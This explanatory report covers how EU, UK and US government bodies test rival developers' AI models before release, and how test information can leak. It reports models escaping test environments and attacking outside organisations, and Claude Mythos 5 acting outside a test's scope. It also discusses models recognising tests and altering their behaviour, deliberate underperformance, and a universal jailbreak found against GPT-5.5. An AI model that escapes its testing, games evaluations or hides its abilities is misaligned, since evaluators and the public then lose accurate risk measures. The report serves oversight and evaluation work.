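# Fairness and leakage in government pre-deployment testing of competing AI developers

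## What government testers do before a model is released

Pre-deployment testing is done on an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do most of it themselves, but governments now do some too. A state evaluator is a government body, or a body acting for one, that tests models it did not build. It usually checks whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether the developer's protections against misuse work. The developers whose models it tests are competitors. If one of them learns more about the test than the others do, its model may appear better or safer than it is, and the government may then worry about the wrong models.

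State evaluators get access to models in different ways. In the United Kingdom, developers voluntarily give access to the AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government (2023) described it as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests by voluntary agreement. China requires developers to register chatbots and assess their safety before opening them to the public. The European Union relies on the AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce against developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026.

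### The European Union's testing powers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice" and says the stronger powers are for cases where discussion is not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes those powers as a ladder. The office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, then require changes or, at the extreme, take the model off the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

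*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes. One is to judge whether the developer is complying with the law when its documents are not enough to tell. The other is to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk on the scale of the whole Union, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including members of that panel, to carry out the evaluation.

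Neither ground provides for a routine check before every release. Article 2(8) of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission still has some power over unreleased models. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and in urgent cases it can order a developer to keep a model off the market while it investigates a suspected breach. But it is disputed whether the Act covers activity inside a laboratory, and the dispute matters in the first cases to come up.

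Those cases began in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

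As of 6 December 2026, there was no report that the Commission had opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which suggests that it had not yet demanded access to either company's models. Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had questioned that reading in October because both incidents happened during testing. If the lawyers are right, the EU can test a model that is on sale but has much less power over one still in development.

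### One test, from access to report

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how a test should run. The Commission might, for example, want to know whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

The AI Office may start with what Article 92 calls a structured dialogue, in which it asks the developer about its own tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a formal request for access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, so the developer learns roughly what the test is about before testing starts. The Commission must also specify the technical form of access. It can ask for API access, which runs the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer may be able to see what the evaluator asks. It can also ask for the source code, the hosting infrastructure, or the weights, which are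 the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would record the evaluator's activity.

The evaluator gives the model a series of test items, each a single question or task. For example, the evaluator might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and instruct it to break into the program. The evaluator records what the model does, scores each attempt and adds up the results. The evaluator may repeat items, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

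After testing, the evaluator has to report back to the developer. A voluntary evaluator can largely choose how much to say, but the Commission has less freedom if the results may lead to a penalty. *Article 94*, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, gives AI developers the procedural rights that manufacturers already have under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The authority must state the "exact grounds" for any measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to be heard before it acts, though in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Before a fine, the developer receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in writing. It can also ask to see the Commission's file.

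The Commission must also keep information confidential. *Article 78*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data and delete it when they no longer need it. It also protects the effectiveness of inspections and audits, which could be read as covering the test itself.

These obligations can conflict. A developer facing a fine because its model did badly on a test will want to see the test items. The European Commission's rules keep its internal documents out of the file, but normally let the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts read the rest without redactions if they agree not to share it. No provision specifies whether test items count as internal documents. If they don't, the outside lawyers and experts could read the test, but the developer's own staff could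 not.

### Three decisions for the evaluator

Whatever its legal powers, an evaluator has to decide:

- what to disclose about the test, before and after it runs;
- what feedback to give each developer about its results;
- how to treat rival developers equally.

Some disclosure is useful because a developer that knows the test format can make sure its model works properly in the test environment, and one that sees example items can point out mistakes in them. But developers can also train on whatever they see, so evaluators usually keep a held-out test set, a group of items that they don't show to developers. On some subjects, the items may also be too dangerous to publish, such as a good set of questions about making a weapon. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge.

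Feedback raises a similar problem after the test. A developer learns little about what to improve from a single score. It learns a great deal from a list of failed items, but it can then correct those particular failures without correcting the weakness that caused them.

Equal access means giving every competitor the same notice, test conditions, number of attempts and feedback. Conditions can differ even when two developers get the same test items. If one provides its weights and the other only API access, the developer providing API access may see the prompts while the other may not. Limited staffing can also lead to unequal treatment. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement,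 told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems a sensible use of a small team, but it means some companies will face closer scrutiny than others.

The EU also treats developers differently on purpose. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act, but Meta has not. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other companies can expect more information requests and have to supply more detail. This difference concerns paperwork, and it would make a test unfair only if it also affected the notice, attempts or feedback each company gets.

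### How information about a test leaks

Leakage is any flow of information about a test to a tested party that can raise the party's score without raising the ability the test measures. If a developer would prefer a low score, the same information can help it get one. Leakage can happen without cheating, and several of the ways it happens are side effects of running any test.

- The evaluator may hand over items, as samples or to help the developer set up the test. The developer can then train on them or on close imitations.
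- With API access, prompts pass through the developer's servers and may stay in its logs. The Commission's power to have logging switched off addresses this. Running the weights on the evaluator's own machines would avoid the problem, though the developer would then have to trust the evaluator with its most valuable property.
- Detailed feedback can reveal items that the developer never saw directly. A close description of a failed task may be enough to write a practice version.
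- Repeated scores give information even when the evaluator reports only a total. A developer can try many versions of its model and keep whichever changes raise the score. This is adaptive overfitting: improving on one particular test set by using its earlier scores as a guide.
- Published items can end up in the text that developers collect from the internet to train models. Contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, can therefore happen without anyone intending it.
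- Staff and contractors may carry knowledge of a test to a developer, by changing jobs or by working for both sides.

Repeated scores can inflate a developer's reported result more than people may expect. If ten versions of a model each have a 50% chance of solving each item on a 200-item test, and luck affects each version independently, their average score will be about 50%. The best of the ten will score about 55% on average, so a developer who reports only that score gains about five points from luck alone.

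For staff and contractors, the European Commission's rules rely mostly on disclosure and vetting. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management or personnel, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Including other developers makes sense because an expert who works for a rival could bias a comparison as much as one who works for the company under test. The developer can object to an expert it thinks is not independent. The outside lawyers and experts who read the file must tell the Commission if they join the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation.

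### Capability tests and safeguard tests

How much an evaluator should tell a developer depends on what the evaluator is testing. A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards reduced, since a refusal shows little about whether the model could have done the task. Leaked test items make this measurement unreliable because a developer can train its model on them to make it look skilled. It can also make the model look harmless by training it to fail or refuse those items while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge in place.

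A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections against misuse hold. The evaluator acts as an attacker and looks for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of requests. Part of the test's purpose is to tell the developer about such flaws, because the developer is the one who can fix them. If the evaluator stays silent, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it.

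Once a developer has blocked a jailbreak, the evaluator can no longer use the same prompts to measure how strong the safeguards are in general, because the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that particular wording. The evaluator therefore needs new attacks for the retest and has reason to keep some in reserve.

Evaluators also have to decide what to tell a developer's rivals. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. If the evaluator warns only the first company, the others stay exposed, but if it warns everyone, it may reveal a competitor's weakness. The UK government suggested in 2023 that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies can tell each other.

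An evaluator that tests both a model's safeguards and its capabilities can keep the feedback separate, giving the developer full details of the safeguard flaws but only broad results for capability.

### A worked example

Two models, A and B, can each solve half of a 200-item test. Model A's developer has seen 40 of the items, while model B's developer has seen none. After further training, model A solves 90% of those 40 items but is no better at the other 160.

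| | 40 leaked items | 160 other items | Total solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 | 80 | 116 | 58% |
| Model B | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50% |

The eight-point gap comes entirely from the leak. If a model's true success rate is *p* and it solves the leaked fraction *f* of the items at rate *q*, it will score *p* + *f*(*q* − *p*). Here that is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.58.

An evaluator who saw only the totals would probably not suspect a problem. On a test of this length, chance alone typically produces a gap of about five points between two equally good models, so eight points looks like a modest lead. An evaluator who knew which items had leaked would see the problem at once, because 90% on the leaked items and 50% on the rest is far too large a difference to be chance. It could then drop the 40 leaked items and find that both models score 50%, though the test would be slightly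 less precise. This is a strong practical reason to record which developer has seen which items.

If both developers received the same 40 items and trained on them with equal success, both models would score 58%. The comparison would be fair, but both scores would be eight points too high. This matters if the government uses the scores themselves as well as the ranking, for example by taking extra precautions with any model that scores above 55%.

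Now suppose the test measures a dangerous skill and model A's developer wants a low score. It trains the model to fail most of the leaked items, so model A solves only 4 of those 40 (10%). Model A still solves 80 of the other 160, for a total score of 42%. It looks clearly less dangerous than model B, although the two models do equally well on the 160 items that model A's developer never saw.

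## How the UK AI Security Institute tests rival models

The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It cannot require companies to provide their models, so it depends on their cooperation. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as a way to inform governments about the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Informing governments favours keeping the tests secret, but helping developers requires the institute to tell them what it found.

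### Choosing models and tests

The institute lacks the capacity to test every model. In 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a focus on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and acknowledges that this could miss others that pose a risk. A company's absence from the institute's results is not evidence that its models are safe or unsafe.

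The tests cover chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, models acting on their own, effects on society, and safeguards. The institute tries to identify a specific way harm could occur, then design a test for it. For example, prompts meant to test the risk from an inexperienced attacker should read as if a novice wrote them. It also wants to decide in advance which results would count as dangerous.

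Testing can go through three stages. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are surprising, testers spend another week or two working with the model by hand. The most worrying cases get several weeks of expert attacks and sometimes studies with human participants. Two rivals can therefore receive very different amounts of scrutiny under the same rule. This approach makes sense for finding dangers, but the results are harder to compare because testers who spend longer with a model usually find more of what it can do.

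The institute guards against bias by writing down its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report before it gets access to the model. Its testers then can't change the standards after seeing whose model did well. They still adjust prompts and tools for each model to bring out its full ability. Scoring a model on the same tasks used for those adjustments would overstate what it can do, so the institute keeps separate tasks for scoring, like a held-out test set.

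The institute treats how much of this adjustment each model should get as an open question, since time before a release is short. The problem may have grown since, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time with models. Testers are more likely to find the full ability of a model they receive two weeks before release than of a rival model they receive three days before.

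### What developers learn

In 2024 the institute kept the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and planned to publish only some of its results. It gave developers feedback but did not guarantee that the feedback was accurate.

The UK AI Security Institute asks developers for a version of the model that does not refuse requests, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, the developer's own test results, and regular technical discussions before and during testing. These discussions help testers avoid underestimating the model, but they can also leak information. An engineer who advises on how to get the best performance on a long hacking task will learn something about the task.

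The institute also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its prompts. Unlike the European Commission, it can't order them to turn logging off, and it may have no way to check that they keep the promise.

The institute protects developers' secrets from one another by assigning a code name to each main company and each pre-release test, and by limiting staff to the information they need. Its approach to feedback is less definite. *Early lessons* says the institute needs to share enough for developers to trust the results and fix problems "without revealing our full testing methodology", and that it is still working out the right amount with the companies. It offers no standard that a developer could use to check whether a rival had learned more.

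### From colours to company names

When the institute published test results in May 2024, it identified the models only by colours, so readers could compare the models but not tell who had made each one. By spring 2026 it was publishing reports on named models.

Naming the models it tests makes the institute's work easier to check. A developer often publishes its own account of a government test, and outsiders can compare it with the institute's account only if they know which model each one covers. Naming models also helps people who defend computer networks know which products to worry about.

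But naming the models also turns a measurement of risk into a contest. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) presented the institute's results as OpenAI catching up with Anthropic. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the precaution of limiting its model's release to a small group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, included the institute's judgement that GPT-5.5 was the strongest performer overall on its short cyber tasks, though within the margin of error.

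A high hacking score can make a model more attractive to security companies, even though it is a warning to governments. A developer might therefore be tempted to train its model for the test or, if it fears restrictions, to make the model do badly. These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did either. The institute can reduce the temptation by publishing only overall trends, as it does in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but then readers learn little about any particular model.

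### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The institute gave both models two kinds of cyber test.

One of the institute's tests was a set of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on the expert tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

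The other was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The range, "The Last Ones", has around 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. The model starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10. Neither model could complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

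These are the best-known figures, but the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave new results for both models.

| Source | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, first Mythos report | 73% | | 3 of 10 | |
| OpenAI, 23 April | | 66.7% ± 15.9 points | | 1 of 10 |
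| Institute's GPT-5.5 results, via The Decoder | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AI Security Institute, later update | | | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 has three different results on the same range, and the order of the two models on the expert tasks depends on the source. GPT-5.5 ranked second on average success rate in OpenAI's card but first in the institute's results about a week later. Extra attempts, corrected scoring or a different version of the model could each cause such differences.

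The gap on the expert tasks is also small. OpenAI's percentages and margins of error are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. On that basis, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. That difference is far too small to rank the models when the margin of error on a similar score is about 16 percentage points.

Ten attempts at the range are even weaker evidence of which model is better. If two models each had a 25% chance of finishing it on each attempt, their totals would still differ in about four out of five comparisons. The later result of 6 against 3 is also weak evidence, since two equally good models would produce a gap of three or more roughly a quarter of the time.

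The average number of steps completed is more informative because it counts partial progress. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The tests therefore support ranking both new models well ahead of older ones, but not ranking one new model above the other. If the institute grouped models whose scores are too close to separate, developers would have less reason to compete over small differences.

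### Whether the conditions matched

The most visible conditions were the same for both models. Each had five attempts at each expert task and ten at the range, and could use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on an expert task and up to 100 million on the range. Their performance was still improving at those limits, so a larger budget might have raised both scores and changed their order.

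It's less clear that the institute tested comparable versions of the developers' models. OpenAI provided one version close to the product it was about to launch and another trained to refuse fewer cyber requests. The institute's Mythos report does not specify whether Anthropic provided a similar pair. Any difference in refusals could affect the scores, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it has the skill.

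Test results also depend on how recent the tested version is. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute concluded that its estimates of what the best AI can do can change with later versions of the same model. A developer that submits an early version may therefore look less capable than a rival that submits a finished one, even if their released products are equally good.

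Test content could also leak through a contractor. The Decoder reported that the institute built its advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. Irregular also tested GPT-5.5 using its own tasks, and OpenAI published the results in its system card. There is no sign that Irregular passed anything on, and few companies have the expertise to write such tasks. But an evaluator that shares a contractor with developers should know which of the contractor's staff wrote its test items, and make sure similar items don't appear in the contractor's work for developers.

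The institute's short tasks are becoming too easy to separate the best models. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute plans to add defences, which will make the tests more realistic but make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

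The UK AI Security Institute has already had to change one test condition, internet access. In a cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but no longer does so. A model with internet access might look up a technique or even a published solution, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

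### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

The institute also tested whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would block malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. Expert testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, which got prohibited answers to every request, including in tasks where the model acted over several turns.

Because the test used OpenAI's own requests, OpenAI can't argue afterwards that it never meant to block them, and the institute does not have to reveal requests of its own. But a developer can train its safeguards on its own list. If GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack, it would have been hard to tell whether its safeguards were strong in general or only on those requests. The failure is easier to interpret, because the safeguards did not hold even on requests that OpenAI had chosen.

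The six hours that one group of experts took on one occasion are a rough measure of how much work an attacker would need. Someone less skilled might take much longer or never succeed. If the institute recorded effort the same way for every developer, it could compare their safeguards without publishing anything about the attacks.

OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. The institute tried to check them but could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also hired outside testers and reported that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and confirmed. These separate tests offer some reassurance but do not replace the check the institute could not complete.

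The testing revealed a serious flaw before release, which gave OpenAI a chance to improve its safeguards. But it ended without verifying the fix, so it did not measure how well the revised safeguards worked. The institute cannot delay a release until it finishes testing, so even a small technical problem can leave its results incomplete.

Even with a working version, repeating the same jailbreak would only have shown whether OpenAI had blocked that attack. A fuller retest would have required the institute to look for a new jailbreak, preferably using requests OpenAI had not seen, and record how long the search took.

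Developers that take part in such work get expert help that their rivals may not get. CyberScoop described a similar collaboration, which ran from May to August 2025, on preventing GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy guidance. The institute has also worked with Anthropic on security. If it does not offer other developers the same help, their safeguards may score worse partly because those developers have had less practice against its testers.

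### Models that recognise a test

A model may work out that it is being tested even if its developer learns nothing about the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran automated behaviour tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

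Other measurements are lower but show the problem in more than one model. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found clear signs of this in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. These figures come from different tests and methods, so they can't show which company's models recognise tests most often. Recognition may also become harder to detect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

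A model is more likely to recognise a familiar test, even if it has never seen the answers. It may be enough that its training data included a description of the test environment, or that its developer trained it on something similar. The institute has published a paper describing its cyber ranges and has run one of them, The Last Ones, on many models. Reusing the range makes results comparable, but each reuse gives developers and their models another chance to become familiar with it.

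A model that recognises a safeguard test may behave more carefully than it would with a real user, and one that recognises a capability test may hide what it can do. Models clearly recognise tests, but how far this changes their results is much less clear. In the post about Mythos 5.2, cheema complained that Anthropic had reported how often the model recognised tests but had offered little estimate of how this changed its behaviour.

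Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 show why deliberate underperformance is difficult to measure. The model scored 99.6% even when it had an incentive to score below 50%. This is limited evidence that it does not hide its abilities, because it showed signs of recognising a test in 52% of those samples and sometimes correctly described it as a test for deliberate underperformance. It might have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

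An evaluator can make its tests less familiar by changing the setting of each one, but then it can't be sure that a change in scores comes from the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep some old tests for comparison and add new, unpublished ones. If a model does well on a safeguard test it has had a chance to learn about and badly on an equally difficult new one, the evaluator should trust the new result more.

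### The models the institute did not receive

The institute's testing depends on developers handing over their models. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

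Later that month, Koopman (2026) reported an explanation in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, published in the London newspaper City AM. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to be sure its own systems were secure first, and that this was its policy "because they're American companies". Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and that the US had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

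Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a group of US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. Koopman wrote that the company appeared to have followed the request. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's model but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The institute could therefore test the new model from only one of the two rivals. Readers might wrongly take the missing score to mean that Anthropic had something to hide, or that its model raised no concerns. A voluntary system also lets developers submit only the models they expect to do well. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the institute can't rule it out for developers in general. It could at least publish a list of the major models it asked for and did not receive.

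The brief restriction ended in October, when the Trump administration reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported the next day that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. He was more careful about whether the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

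A US-first rule would affect comparisons even if the UK eventually received every model. If US testers found a problem and the developer fixed it, the UK institute would see the improved version, while a model from a company outside the US would arrive without that round of feedback. To compare the models fairly, the institute would need to know what earlier testing each had been through and, ideally, have access to the version from before any fixes.

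### Whether to make testing compulsory

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but testing by the institute was still voluntary in September 2026. Koopman's newspaper reported at the time that Parliament had summoned OpenAI and Anthropic over fears that the UK's AI rules were "not fit for future". In October the government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

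The law could require every major developer to submit its models, with the same notice and kinds of access. Developers could no longer choose which models the institute saw, and the institute would not have to worry that a developer might respond to a critical report by withholding its next model.

But the duty might not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because a UK law would most naturally cover models offered in the UK, and Anthropic at first offered this one only to US organisations. The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty with models that are not yet on the market. Even under a broader law, the UK could order an American company to hand over a model that the US government had asked it to hold back.

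Compulsion might also make developers less open. OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute prototypes and internal guidance in 2025, but a company facing possible penalties might hand over only what the law required. If the government could punish a developer for a bad result, the developer would want to see the test items to challenge it, a problem the EU already has. Other governments might also impose their own requirements. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a confusing set of overlapping tests.

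A law requiring developers to give the institute access to their models, but setting no pass mark, would ease some of these problems. The institute could test every major model offered in the UK and publish its findings. Developers would have less need to see the test items because no penalty would depend on their scores. But the institute still couldn't stop a company from releasing a model before anyone had checked a fix, as happened with GPT-5.5.

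## US testing agreements with five competing developers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depends on voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration gave it the CAISI name in June 2025 and by October 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

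OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

### What the agreements cover

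The main public account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under the agreements, the government can test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If some models are tested with full safeguards, refusals could lower their scores relative to competitors'. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can be done on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

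Classified testing protects dangerous test items well because the company's ordinary staff can't see them, but it may also limit feedback. A developer with many security-cleared employees could learn more from a classified result than a rival with few, even if CAISI offered both the same briefing.

NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so developers presumably learn at least some of their results. It also mentions regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several government agencies, but does not say whether that feedback reaches the companies.

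Several terms that decide whether a test is fair are not public:

- how long before release each developer hands over its model;
- whether CAISI gets the weights or only API access, and who can log its prompts;
- how many attempts each model gets;
- what each developer learns about its results, and whether it can dispute them;
- whether CAISI retests a model after a fix;
- what CAISI tells a developer's competitors.

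NIST has not published the agreements, so outsiders can't check whether the terms match, and the companies may not know either. CAISI negotiated with them at different times and under two administrations, and the agreements leave room to adapt as AI changes, so the terms could differ even if nobody intended to favour anyone. CAISI could reduce the doubt without revealing test items or trade secrets by publishing a standard agreement and listing any departures from it. It could also promise each developer any better terms it later gives a rival, which wouldn't reveal them either.

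The government has instead made the agreements harder to find. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the three new agreements six days after posting it. The link later led to CAISI's general website, which lacked the details, according to TNW's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Little information was lost, since NIST's site carries the announcement, which never contained the agreements' terms. But the department gave no reason for the removal, and Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking for one in August.

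### Private feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the best-documented case of CAISI's feedback to developers. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and improve how the companies measure security. Both companies strengthened their systems as a result and wrote about the changes on their blogs.

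NIST called the flaws "security issues" and referred readers to the companies' blogs for details. Its notice did not mention a retest, so it is good evidence that the feedback led to changes but weaker evidence that they worked.

The arrangement also let the two companies decide how much the public and their competitors learned. NIST did not mention warning any other developer. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements more than seven months later. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal route to government security help, while their rivals had announced no such arrangement. If a rival's product had a similar weakness, its engineers would have had to find it themselves or recognise it from a blog post.

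CAISI could share such findings more evenly by waiting until the affected company has fixed a flaw, then sending a general description of it to every developer with an agreement. Withholding the company's name would not have helped in 2025, when only two developers had agreements. With five, it helps a little, though engineers who know each other's products might still guess which company had the flaw.

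It's hard to tell how much useful feedback CAISI has given since. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found in July 2026 that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable credited the UK institute with finding several flaws and CAISI with none. Transformer took this as a sign that the British testers were better at finding flaws. The UK institute does have more money, but CAISI may have found flaws that were classified or that the companies chose not to mention.

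### Published tests of Chinese models

CAISI handles Chinese models differently. It publishes detailed results that name the developer. It usually doesn't need the developer's help to test them, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task.

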